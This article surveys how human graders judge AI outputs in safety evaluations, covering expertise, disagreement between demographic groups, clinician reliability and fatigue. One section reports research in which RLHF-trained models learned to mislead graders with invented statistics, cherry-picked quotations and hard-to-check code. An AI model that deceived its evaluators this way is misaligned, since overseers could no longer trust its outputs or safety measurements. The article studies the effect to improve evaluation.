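Assigning outputs to graders with the relevant expertise can improve accuracy more than adding graders. Suppose 30 per cent of graders know enough chemistry to judge technical outputs correctly 95 per cent of the time, and the rest are right 55 per cent of the time. The majority of three graders chosen at random is right 75 per cent of the time, well below the 95 per cent for one chemist alone. If the other graders share a misconception and are right only 30 per cent of the time, the majority of three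 is right 49 per cent of the time. Adding more randomly chosen graders then lowers accuracy, because the others outvote the chemists.

If the evaluator doesn't know who has which expertise, she can let graders decline outputs. Google's contractors could do this until December 2024, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relays a TechCrunch report on internal guidance. Under the old guidelines, people rating Gemini were supposed to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, such as in coding or mathematics. The new guidelines required them to rate the parts they understood and add a note, rather than skip prompts that needed specialist knowledge. They could still skip prompts with a large part missing, or harmful content that required special consent forms. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses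 outside their area* gives the example of a niche cardiology question that a contractor with no scientific background could previously have skipped.

One contractor objected that skipping had been meant to pass the prompt to someone better qualified. Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms. Engadget gives no figures for the new rule's effect on accuracy. The rule could work if graders score accuracy separately from style and the evaluator discards the accuracy scores of graders who say they lack the knowledge. If graders give one overall score, a well-written but dangerous answer could pass.

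Letting graders decline outputs has its own risks. The evaluator has to reassign declined outputs, because otherwise the failure rate would cover only the easier ones. Graders also have to recognise what they don't know, and a grader is unlikely to decline an output she finds convincing.

### Outputs that persuade

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to produce outputs that score highly with a reward model built from people's ratings. If people sometimes approve wrong answers, this training can reward the model for producing wrong answers that are convincing.

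Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people grade outputs from the same models before and after training. In a reading task, 35 experienced readers saw a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice and argument. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. For reading, the researchers used two reward models, one based on general ratings of chatbots and the other on ratings of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how people checked programs.

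The training raised people's approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the outputs were correct. The last column of the table is calculated from the one before it, assuming that graders make mistakes independently and that every wrong output is equally convincing.

| Task and source of reward | Graders' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs a grader approved | Wrong outputs a majority of three would approve |
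|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general ratings | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 45% → 79% |
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 37% → 72% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 21% → 47% |

Before the training, a majority vote of three graders would have caught more wrong programs than a single grader. After the training, it would have made almost no difference, and on the reading task it would have done worse than a single grader. Between 71 and 90 per cent of graders made more errors after the training, depending on the task and reward, so a few gullible graders do not explain the result.

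Missing an unsafe output in a safety evaluation is equivalent to approving a wrong answer. Graders' sensitivity can therefore fall when the model under test becomes more persuasive, even if the graders have not changed. Having the same people grade every model removes differences between graders, but their sensitivity can still differ between models, and the more persuasive model may wrongly appear safer. As with autograders, the evaluator should measure sensitivity separately for each model.

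Wen and colleagues studied correctness, not safety, and used small models with about 7 billion parameters. When they trained models to be correct instead of to win approval, the models misled people far less often. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical follow-up, attributes the original result to a flawed reward that scores a persuasive style above an honest one. Larger models can also persuade people. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than paid people at steering participants towards correct answers, and warns that the same skill can make false claims convincing. Its participants were not grading outputs, so the study does not show how often a grader would be misled.

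Giving graders more time might help. The passages in the reading task averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed, but the graders had only three minutes. For the price of one person reading the whole passage, an evaluator could hire five people for three minutes each. Going by the figures for general ratings, a majority of those five would approve 84 per cent of the wrong answers, so the single reader would do better even if she approved 80 per cent of them.

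Wen and colleagues did not test longer time limits, so their benefit is unknown. The reference answers come from people who read without a time limit, which suggests that careful readers can do much better. But on the programming task, a little more effort was not enough. Graders spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests. These programs had fewer separate functions and were harder to read, so graders relied on their tests, and faulty programs could pass all of them.

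The evaluator could also ask graders to check single claims. In one example, the trained model supported its answer with made-up economic statistics, and a grader cited them as a reason to agree. A grader asked only whether those figures appeared in the passage would have had a much easier job, and would not have needed to see the argument built on them. Checking single claims would not catch every misleading answer, because the trained models also cherry-picked genuine quotations and drew false conclusions from them. Someone still has to judge the whole output, because a set of instructions can be dangerous even if each step looks harmless.

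Wen and colleagues did not test more detailed forms of feedback. Dev and colleagues tried something similar with autograders, which they had mark each required element of a biology answer separately. This reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's average error from 26.3 to 15.5 per cent of the scale. GPT-4.1's average error rose from 12.0 to 14.4 per cent, but that change was within the margin of error. Separate checks may therefore help weaker graders most, though human graders could respond differently.

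### Length, tone and flattery

Some features of an output can sway graders even when the model has not learned to exploit them. Wen and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, long-winded or flattering. They do not give the size of these effects, and their own experiment did not vary length or tone separately.

An evaluator can measure the effect of assertive wording on her own graders. She takes outputs whose correct labels she knows, writes a plain version and an assertive version of each with the same content, and shows each grader one of the two at random. Suppose the graders flag 80 per cent of the unsafe outputs in the plain version and 65 per cent in the assertive one. If their specificity is 0.9 for both, a pass multiplies the odds that an output is unsafe by 0.22 for the plain version and 0.39 for the assertive one. The routing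 rule should use 0.39 for assertive outputs. The evaluator needs about 135 labels of unsafe outputs in each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap this large at the 5 per cent significance level.

She should not estimate the effect just by comparing long outputs with short ones in the evaluation, because long outputs may contain more harmful detail, and graders would then be right to flag them more often.

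Flattery raises a different allocation problem because it depends on who is reading. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) compares how novices solve problems with a model that echoes their beliefs and with one that corrects them. According to its subtitle, sycophantic models mislead novices. If graders judge their own conversations with a model, the model may tailor its replies to their views. The evaluator can reduce this risk by giving each conversation to a grader who did not take part in it and who, preferably, does not share the participant's views.

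### Switching to a different kind of grader

When graders of one kind share a weakness, the evaluator may gain more by adding a label from a different kind of grader than by adding another from the same kind. Suppose errors have a correlation of 0.4 between two graders of the same kind and 0.1 between graders of different kinds. Ten labels from one kind are then equivalent to 2.2 independent labels, while just two labels, one from each of two kinds, are equivalent to 1.8. The second kind still has to be reasonably accurate, since a weak grader can outvote or dilute a good one. For six of the nine models in Kohli's panel, removing that model alone raised the majority's accuracy.

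Kohli leaves open whether panels that mix people and autograders would restore much independence. The Google DeepMind fact-checking study is somewhat encouraging, because people were more accurate than the autograder on the sentences where it was least confident. But people and autograders may still share weaknesses. For example, elaborate writing misled the autograder Jev, and long-winded answers can mislead people too.

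Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, provide a rule for deciding when to switch. The rule tracks both the probability that the current label is right and the probability that a shared bias is affecting the graders. A simplified example shows why this matters. An output has an even chance of being safe, and each grader normally judges it correctly 80 per cent of the time. There is also a 10 per cent chance that some feature of the output makes every grader pass it, whether or not it is safe.

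| Passes in a row | Probability safe, ignoring the bias | Probability safe, allowing for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 75% |
| 3 | 98% | 84% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 66% |

Once three graders have passed an output, each further pass makes it look less safe. Ten unbiased graders would probably make at least one mistake even on a safe output, so if all ten pass it, a shared bias is the more likely explanation. More labels from the same kind of grader cannot settle whether the output is safe.

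At each step, the rule compares the expected costs of accepting the label, asking another grader to check it, getting a new label, paying for a final ruling, and leaving the output unresolved. In simulations where shared bias made repeated checks unreliable, it reduced the combined cost of mistakes and labels by an average of 4.65 per cent, compared with tracking the two probabilities separately. Planning several steps ahead, rather than one, reduced the cost by an average of 10.05 per cent. In a test on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the rule made no labelling errors and cost 17 per cent less than the one-step version.

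These comparisons do not measure how well the rule would work with human safety graders. The planner also needs an estimate of how strongly each feature sways each kind of grader. An evaluator could get this by showing each kind of grader plain and assertive versions of the same outputs.

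## Disagreement over what counts as unsafe

The methods described so far mostly assume that each output has a correct label, which graders sometimes miss. Graders can also disagree about what "unsafe" means. When they do, collecting more labels may not resolve the disagreement, and the evaluator's choice of graders can determine whether an output is judged unsafe.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, trace disagreement to three sources. The first is operational failure, in which a grader misunderstands the task or carries it out badly. She may, for example, mark a reply as unsafe because the user wrote something vile, although the instructions ask her to judge only the reply. The remedy is better training and checks. The second is policy ambiguity, in which a rule can be read in several ways. A ban on offensive language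 doesn't settle whether a model may quote such language for teaching, so the evaluator needs to rewrite the rule. The third is a difference in values, in which graders disagree about what causes harm. A clearer rule would settle what they should record but wouldn't change their minds, and someone has to decide whose views the evaluation should reflect.

Majority vote treats disagreement the same way whatever its cause. If a third of graders dissent, the votes don't show whether they misread the task or saw a harm that the others didn't. Taking the majority label corrects the error in the first case but discards their view in the second.

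### The DICES conversations

Separating the sources of disagreement requires many labels per output and some information about the graders. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides both. The smaller of its two sets contains the 350 conversations used in the earlier simulations of panel size. In each conversation, a person tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer within five turns. The researchers recruited 123 graders in the United States, aiming for equal numbers in 12 groups that combined three age bands with four ethnic groups. Every grader labelled every conversation, so the groups can be compared directly. The researchers then removed 19 graders for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 graders and 36,400 overall ratings.

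Graders answered 16 safety questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy. A single "yes" made the grader's overall rating "unsafe", so small error rates on individual questions add up. If a grader had a 2 per cent chance of wrongly answering "yes" to each question, and these errors were independent, the grader would rate 28 per cent of entirely safe conversations as unsafe. Just over 60 per cent of the ratings were "safe", 33 per cent "unsafe" and 6 per cent "unsure".

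A trust and safety specialist also labelled each conversation, and five others checked the label. On 30 per cent of conversations, the specialists chose "unsafe" and the majority of graders chose "safe". The reverse happened on 4 per cent. Switching from the graders' majority to the specialists' labels would therefore raise the chatbot's measured failure rate by 26 percentage points for the same replies.

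### Tracing disagreement to its source

Asking graders to explain every label is expensive, and people often misreport their own reasons. Oesterling and colleagues instead inferred each grader's rules from their labels on conversations in the DICES dataset.

1. A language model tags each conversation with the concepts it contains, such as "user asks for advice" or "model changes the subject". The tags record what is there, not whether it is harmful.
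2. For each grader, an algorithm finds a short list of rules that predicts her "unsafe" labels. Each rule is a combination of concepts. The prediction is "unsafe" if any rule applies and "safe" otherwise.
3. The algorithm does the same for the specialists' labels.
4. The researchers look for rules that appear on the grader's list and not on the specialists'.

Some graders had rules that applied when the user said something harmful and the chatbot replied safely. The researchers classed this as an operational failure because these graders were judging the whole conversation. Other graders flagged replies that changed the subject without refusing or correcting the user, and others objected to follow-up questions about harmful topics. The researchers classed both as ambiguities because, although the specialists had labelled the examples safe, the policy did not say whether changing the subject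 was enough or whether follow-up questions were acceptable.

To look for differences in values, they fitted rules to the majority label within each demographic group. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot later spoke warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial graders considered this unsafe, while older graders were more likely to accept it. In another, college-educated graders objected to a reply about tea for a cough, which they could have read as medical advice, but graders with less formal education did not.

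How to rate the Everest conversation depends on whether changing the subject is an adequate response, a question the researchers elsewhere treat as an ambiguity in the policy. They acknowledge that the boundary between ambiguous rules and differing values is blurred, since clarifying a rule often means choosing between values. An evaluator could separate the two by asking graders both whether an output breaks the rule and whether they personally think it is harmful. If graders agree more on the first question after the rule is rewritten but remain as divided as before on the second, the remaining disagreement is about values.

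The method worked well in a test with a known answer. The researchers had the same language model label outputs twice, once told to treat weapons as safe and once told to treat drugs as safe, and the inferred rules reflected the difference. On two public datasets, lists of rules predicted only 71 to 83 per cent of five language models' labels. The evidence about people is weaker, because nobody knows their true rules. Oesterling and colleagues describe the DICES data as having 123 graders. If they used all 123, some of the unusual rules may come from the 19 whose work Aroyo and colleagues had rejected.

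### Differences between demographic groups

In one conversation from the DICES dataset, the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García et al., 2023) reports that 61 of the 104 graders called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Of the 23 Black graders, 70 per cent called it unsafe, compared with 36 per cent of the 25 White graders. The researchers suggest that generations of racial violence explain the difference. The gaps by age and gender were smaller, with 55 per cent of Gen Z graders calling it unsafe against 67 per cent of those in Generation X or older, and 61 per cent of women against 55 per cent of men.

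The researchers chose this conversation as an illustration. Two groups of this size with identical, evenly divided views would still differ by this much about 2 per cent of the time, so a few such gaps among 350 conversations would be weak evidence of real disagreement. The main analysis, which covers 1,340 conversations and 252 graders, is stronger evidence. It uses a multilevel model that, like the Rasch model, allows for differences between both graders and outputs, and it also allows demographic traits to interact. Ethnicity and gender had strong combined effects, particularly for South Asian and East Asian women. Graders of every ethnicity responded to how harmful a conversation was, and Indigenous and South Asian graders responded most. However, the pool included only ten Indigenous graders, so their result may not generalise.

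Differences between groups also appear when people judge images. For *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), Rastogi, Teh and colleagues had about 630 people from 30 demographic groups rate about 1,000 AI-generated images. If a woman and a man rated the same kind of image, the woman would give the higher harm score about 55 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. If a Black grader and a White grader did so, the Black grader would give the higher score 57 per cent of the time. These differences were statistically significant but small compared with the differences between individuals, so a grader's group is a poor guide to how they will rate any one image.

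*Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) analyses what appear to be the same ratings. Graders had rated, on a scale from 0 to 4, how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought other people would find it.

| Average score | Harmful to me | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| Black graders | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| White graders | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |

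The gap between Black and White graders is 0.39 points on the first question and 0.19 on the second. The gap between women and men is 0.21 on the first and 0.08 on the second. An evaluator who asks only whether an output is "harmful" leaves graders to choose which of these questions to answer, so some of the apparent disagreement may come from graders answering different questions.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether women and non-White graders were reacting to images of people like themselves. The gap between a grader's two scores was 0.155 points smaller for women than for men, and still 0.140 points smaller after the researchers removed 350 sexual or gender-related images. Removing 200 images about race or nationality left the difference between White and non-White graders almost unchanged. The groups therefore differed in much the same way whether or not the images depicted them.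 Sending images of women to women, and all other images to whoever is available, would miss most of the difference between women and men.

A group's average strictness can also be a poor guide to how its members grade a particular output. Black graders gave higher harm scores on average, but for one image, generated from a prompt that invoked the n-word, every Black grader who saw it called it safe and every other grader called it unsafe. Subtracting a fixed amount from each group's scores to correct for its strictness would make the labels for this image worse.

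Specialists are not always stricter than the public. In the image study, a quarter of the images were safe according to most of the specialists but unsafe according to the diverse graders, the opposite of the usual pattern in DICES. The disagreement was greatest for images involving bias, and Rastogi and colleagues suggest that the specialists' policy may have gaps there.

### How the panel and the aggregation rule decide the verdict

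Suppose an evaluator can send the lynching-tree conversation to either of two panels, and calls it unsafe if more than half of the panel flags it. One panel is 80 per cent White and 20 per cent Black, and the other is 20 per cent White and 80 per cent Black. If each White grader flags the conversation with probability 0.36 and each Black grader with probability 0.70, the chance of an "unsafe" verdict from each panel is as follows.

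| Number of graders | Mostly White panel | Mostly Black panel |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36% | 75% |
| 25 | 22% | 92% |
| 105 | 6% | 99.8% |

With 25 graders, the expected number of flags is 10.7 on the mostly White panel and 15.8 on the mostly Black one, so the panels' most likely verdicts are opposite. Adding graders makes each panel's verdict more consistent, which makes the two panels more likely to disagree. An evaluator who repeats the exercise with new graders in the same proportions would see a reassuringly stable result, whichever panel she had chosen.

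The evaluator can also reverse the verdict by reweighting the labels, without replacing any graders. In the full DICES pool, 59 per cent of graders flagged the conversation. But the researchers recruited for balance between groups, so the pool does not match any particular population. If the evaluator weights the labels to represent an audience that is 60 per cent White, 13 per cent Black and 27 per cent from other groups, the share falls to 48 per cent and the majority verdict becomes "safe". The result of a majority vote therefore depends on a choice of population, even if the evaluator never states one.

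Reporting results by group makes the disagreement visible, but needs many labels. With 25 graders in a group, the share who flag an output has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Treating an output as unsafe whenever any group objects is even riskier. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding under-represented groups' distinctive rules to the majority's, so that nothing those groups consider harmful is left out. A cruder version would count an output as unsafe if most graders in any one group flagged it. If there are five groups of 20 graders, and 40 per cent of the people each group represents would flag a given output, at least one group will show a majority for "unsafe" by chance about half the time.

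Alternatively, the evaluator can report the full distribution: 59 per cent of graders called the conversation unsafe, 34 per cent called it safe and 8 per cent were unsure. This avoids a premature verdict, but it does not show who objected, and a decision about release eventually requires a cut-off. If she stores each label with its grader's relevant characteristics, others can apply their own weights and cut-offs later.

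In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) make the choice of labelers explicit. Their system uses a dataset that includes information about the person who gave each label.

1. A model learns to predict how each person in the dataset would label a new item.
2. The user of the system allocates the seats on a jury, for example six women and six men, divided equally among four ethnic groups.
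3. The system repeatedly draws people who fit those seats, predicts their labels and combines the results into a verdict.
4. It shows how the predicted votes divided, and can search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

In the lynching-tree example, the verdict of a large panel made up only of Black and White graders changes once more than 59 per cent of them are White. An evaluator could publish that threshold with the verdict to show readers how much the result depends on the panel's racial makeup.

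Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries for judging toxic comments. Non-White people had 2.9 times as much representation on these juries as in the original dataset, and non-binary people had 31.5 times as much. Using these juries changed 14 per cent of the verdicts. The model used to predict individual jurors' ratings was off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that makes the same prediction for everyone.

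A simulated jury costs almost nothing per output, but its votes are predictions from old labels. Those predictions may be wrong for a new kind of harm, or for a group with few people in the original data. The evaluator should therefore have real members of the jury's groups label a sample of the outputs. Someone must also decide how to allocate the jury's seats, which is the hardest decision. The 18 moderators' choices show what they considered fair, but an affected community might disagree.

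When an autograder grades most outputs, an evaluator might look for people whose judgement it fails to reproduce. Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, found that four language models diverged more from some demographic groups than from others when labelling social media content. They suggest sending uncertain cases to the reviewers whose labels differ most from the model's. They did not test this rule, and it could favour careless reviewers, whose labels also differ greatly from the model's.

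### Disagreement among clinicians

Graders with professional training also disagree. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists judged replies about serious mental health situations. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77 per cent of the time, which OpenAI calls fair reliability.

These agreement percentages are not corrected for chance. If each clinician judged half of the replies undesirable, they would correspond to a Cohen's kappa of 0.42 to 0.54. If each judged a fifth undesirable, kappa would be 0.09 to 0.28. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for its tests, so clinicians might agree more often on ordinary ones.

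*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* looked more closely at why clinicians differ. Three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies on eight factors after calibrating on a shared rubric. Their inter-rater reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is a common minimum for acceptable reliability. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm and least about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. On one factor, they agreed less than chance would predict.

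Some psychiatrists consistently scored higher than others, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale, a pattern that random error would not produce. In interviews, each described a coherent approach. One put safety first, another prioritised keeping the person engaged, and the third emphasised cultural context. Averaging their scores can produce a rating that none of them would defend. But with only three psychiatrists, the study cannot show how common each approach is. An evaluator who happened to hire three clinicians with the same approach might get excellent agreement and never learn that other approaches exist.

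In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) obtained much better agreement on a similar subject. They tested VERA-MH, a benchmark for how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. Six clinicians trained on its rubric, and three of them rated each of 90 simulated conversations. The form broke five broad aspects of safety into 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot failed to offer crisis resources when the user needed them. The worst behaviour on each aspect determined its rating. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77, and all three clinicians agreed on 74.7 per cent of ratings.

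Any two of Bentley and colleagues' clinicians agreed about 83 per cent of the time, based on the number of unanimous and split decisions, even though they had four possible ratings. Their alpha of 0.77 is therefore not equivalent to OpenAI's 77 per cent. *VERA-MH* (2026) says that narrower questions and a flow structure that guides graders through them helped clinicians and autograders reach similar agreement. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), non-specialist graders also reached substantial agreement about replies to users with psychosis, using criteria developed with psychologists and psychiatrists.

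In the suicide-risk study, one doctoral-level psychologist and two counsellors or therapists rated each conversation. When the vote split two to one, the psychologist was in the minority in only 7 of 113 cases. Her rating therefore matched the panel's final rating 98 per cent of the time overall, compared with an average of about 88 per cent for each of the others. If the aim is to reproduce this panel's consensus, one psychologist's label may do nearly as well as three clinicians' labels. But her own vote counts towards that consensus, so the 98 per cent figure overstates how well she would predict an independent panel's rating.

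None of this shows that the rubric is right. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the benchmark, and they received feedback on their agreement after each batch of 30 conversations. They may have learned to apply the company's view consistently. Comparing them with the three psychiatrists also doesn't isolate the effect of a detailed rubric, because the replies, rating scales and clinicians all differed. A better test would have one group of clinicians rate the same replies, some using a general rubric and others a specific one.

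### One policy or several points of view

Evaluators have the strongest reason to treat disagreement as information when they want to know how an output will affect people. Suppose a group makes up 13 per cent of users, and 70 per cent of its members find an output harmful, compared with 36 per cent of other users. Only 40 per cent of all users would flag the output, so a large representative panel would almost always pass it by majority vote. If the harm falls mainly on that group, the result is misleading. Disagreement can also expose a bad policy, as it may have done with the biased images that specialists considered safe.

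A single written policy is better for comparing models. If the panel for the lynching-tree conversation changed from mostly White to mostly Black between two evaluations, the expected share of graders flagging the same chatbot reply would rise from 43 to 63 per cent. A policy holds the standard constant if graders apply it consistently. It also lets outsiders see and criticise the value judgements behind a failure rate, which is hard when those judgements depend on whom the evaluator hired. And it gives the evaluator grounds to correct graders who misread the task, whereas respecting every disagreement would preserve their errors.

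The choice of graders therefore depends on the claim the evaluator wants to make. To report that a model broke an organisation's rules in 4 per cent of conversations, the evaluator needs one policy and graders who know it well. If the claim is that people from the communities the organisation serves consider the model safe, the evaluator needs a panel from those communities and separate results for each. Some questions are matters of fact, such as whether instructions for making a toxin would work, and for that the evaluator needs a chemist rather than a vote or a range of perspectives.

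An evaluator who wants to measure both compliance with a written policy and people's own views of what is unsafe can divide her budget. Trained graders apply the policy to every output in the main sample, and a larger, more varied panel gives its own views on a small part of it. That part should include some outputs on which the trained graders disagreed and some chosen at random. Random selection can catch harms that the policy overlooks, since the trained graders may unanimously pass outputs that contain them.

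## Fatigue, practice and exposure to harmful content

The routing rules in earlier sections treat each grader's sensitivity and specificity as fixed, but both can change during a shift and over the weeks of an evaluation as graders tire and learn. Those in Google DeepMind's fact-checking study seem to have learned. Suppose two models each fail 4 per cent of the time, and a grader reads all of model A's outputs and then all of model B's. If her sensitivity rises from 0.90 to 0.94 between the two sets and her specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.91, she will flag 8.4 per cent of A's outputs and 12.4 per cent of B's, and model B will wrongly appear more dangerous.

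### Measuring the change

The most direct way to measure changes in a grader's accuracy is to use gold questions, which are outputs whose correct labels the evaluator already knows. She mixes them into the work and compares each grader's results by week, or by hour of the shift. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a hospital study in which researchers mixed 50 cancers and 50 healthy cases into radiologists' normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. Tracking a change takes more cases than that. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.80, the evaluator needs about 200 unsafe gold questions in each period, so she will usually have to pool several graders' answers.

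Having a grader label the same outputs again can show whether her standard has changed, without an answer key. If she reverses 30 of her earlier labels, 15 in each direction, she is probably just inconsistent. If 25 of the 30 change from "safe" to "unsafe", her standard has probably changed, since a split that uneven would arise by chance only about three times in 10,000.

Response times and runs of identical labels cost nothing to collect but are harder to interpret. A grader who speeds up may have stopped reading carefully, or may know the policy better. A long run of "safe" may mean that she is on autopilot, or that the outputs are safe. If she gives label k to a share pₖ of outputs, and the outputs arrive in random order, the average run length is about

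1 / (1 − Σₖ pₖ²).

When failures are rare, run length is a weak indicator of attention, because a careful grader who flags 4 per cent of outputs will produce runs of 13 identical labels on average.

### Seven batches of tweets

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, used several of these measures on one labelling project. Three students who were native speakers of Setswana labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After a training round, they labelled seven batches of about 500 tweets. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, measured by a version of kappa that assumes chance would spread labels evenly over the categories.

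Average run length rose over the same period, from 1.4–1.5 labels in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. The rise was consistent for two of the three students. The researchers read this as a sign of autopilot, but a change in the mix of labels could also lengthen runs. By the formula above, careful students would produce runs of about 1.6 with the final mix of labels. If the share of positive tweets had dropped from 15 to 8 per cent in the later batches, they would produce runs of about 1.75 with no loss of attention.

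Labeling speed was a poor predictor of agreement. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but most of that drop came between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady. The students were no quicker on tweets they disagreed about than on the others.

The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students had labelled a tweet.

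| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label a tweet at the same time share a similar state of mind, and they recommend fixed time windows for each batch. Another possible explanation is that the students worked together. They often confused negative with neutral tweets, so near-perfect agreement is surprising, and many of their labels were made within a minute of each other. They could not see one another's labels in the software, but they may have talked. If they did, the agreement shows little about accuracy. The time gaps also grew from under a day in the first two batches to over 20 days in the last, as exams approached, so the effect of the gap is hard to separate from the effects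 of other changes.

The study used only three graders, had no answer key, and tested a task unrelated to safety. It is good evidence that a single overall agreement figure (here 0.76) can hide a steep decline, but weak evidence about what caused the decline.

### Rare failures are easier to miss

People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. People missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

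The usual explanation comes from signal detection theory. The grader forms an impression of how dangerous each output is and flags it if that impression is above some threshold. Her ability to tell safe from unsafe outputs is separate from where she sets the threshold. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds rose by a large amount (1.80 on a standardised scale), but their ability to tell targets from other items did not detectably change. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners were affected about as much as novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be lower. All the tasks were visual searches.

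A higher threshold can be an improvement, depending on how bad misses are relative to false flags. If the grader from the first section, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, raises her threshold by 0.8 standard deviations, her sensitivity falls to about 0.69 and her specificity rises to 0.993. On 1,000 outputs, 40 of them unsafe, she now misses about 13 instead of 4, but her false flags fall from 48 to 7. She makes fewer mistakes in total, so she would be right to change if all mistakes were equally bad. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false flag, the change doubles the total harm from her mistakes.

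Majority voting doesn't correct this kind of shared shift. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells among images of white blood cells. When 10 per cent of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1 per cent of them, and majority votes by groups of seven students missed more.

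How often each kind of target appears also affects whether people spot it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92 per cent of illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. A grader who often sees harassment could still overlook the one output in a thousand that gives useful help with a pathogen.

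Some misses may come from inattention instead. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that were present either 10 or 50 per cent of the time, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. The evaluator can look for the difference between inattention and a raised threshold in her gold question results. If the grader above passed 30 per cent of outputs without reading them, her sensitivity would fall to 0.63 and she would still flag 3.5 per cent of safe outputs. If her sensitivity fell to 0.63 because she raised her threshold, she would flag only about 0.5 per cent of safe outputs. A break might help an inattentive grader, but there is less reason to expect it to help one who has raised her threshold.

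### Rare failures can also widen the category

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) found the opposite effect. In the experiment closest to grading, 84 students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. For half the students, a third of the proposals were clearly unethical throughout. For the rest, that share fell in stages to about 4 per cent. By the end, the second group rejected the kind of ambiguous proposals it had accepted at the start. The first group's standards did not change, so tiredness alone cannot explain the shift.

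In a version where people judged whether dots were blue or purple, the effect persisted despite a warning that blue dots would become rarer, an instruction to be consistent, and payment for following that instruction.

In a safety evaluation, this could hide progress. Suppose an update halves a model's failure rate from 8 to 4 per cent. A grader whose sensitivity stayed at 0.90 and specificity at 0.95 would report a fall from 11.8 to 8.4 per cent. If she began flagging milder outputs because real failures were scarcer, and her sensitivity rose to 0.94 while her specificity fell to 0.91, she would instead report a rise from 11.8 to 12.4 per cent.

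Whether rarity raises or lowers the threshold for reporting a target seems to depend largely on feedback. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) compared the two effects directly. When people learn after each answer whether they were right, they constantly hear that "no target" was correct and become reluctant to report one. Without feedback, they may start to doubt their idea of the target and widen it. Caruso and colleagues found larger upward shifts in studies that gave feedback after every answer. They also describe recent experiments on road hazards and blood cells in which removing feedback eliminated the upward shift but didn't reliably cause a downward one. The blood-cell experiments, in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, found this pattern in both experts and novices.

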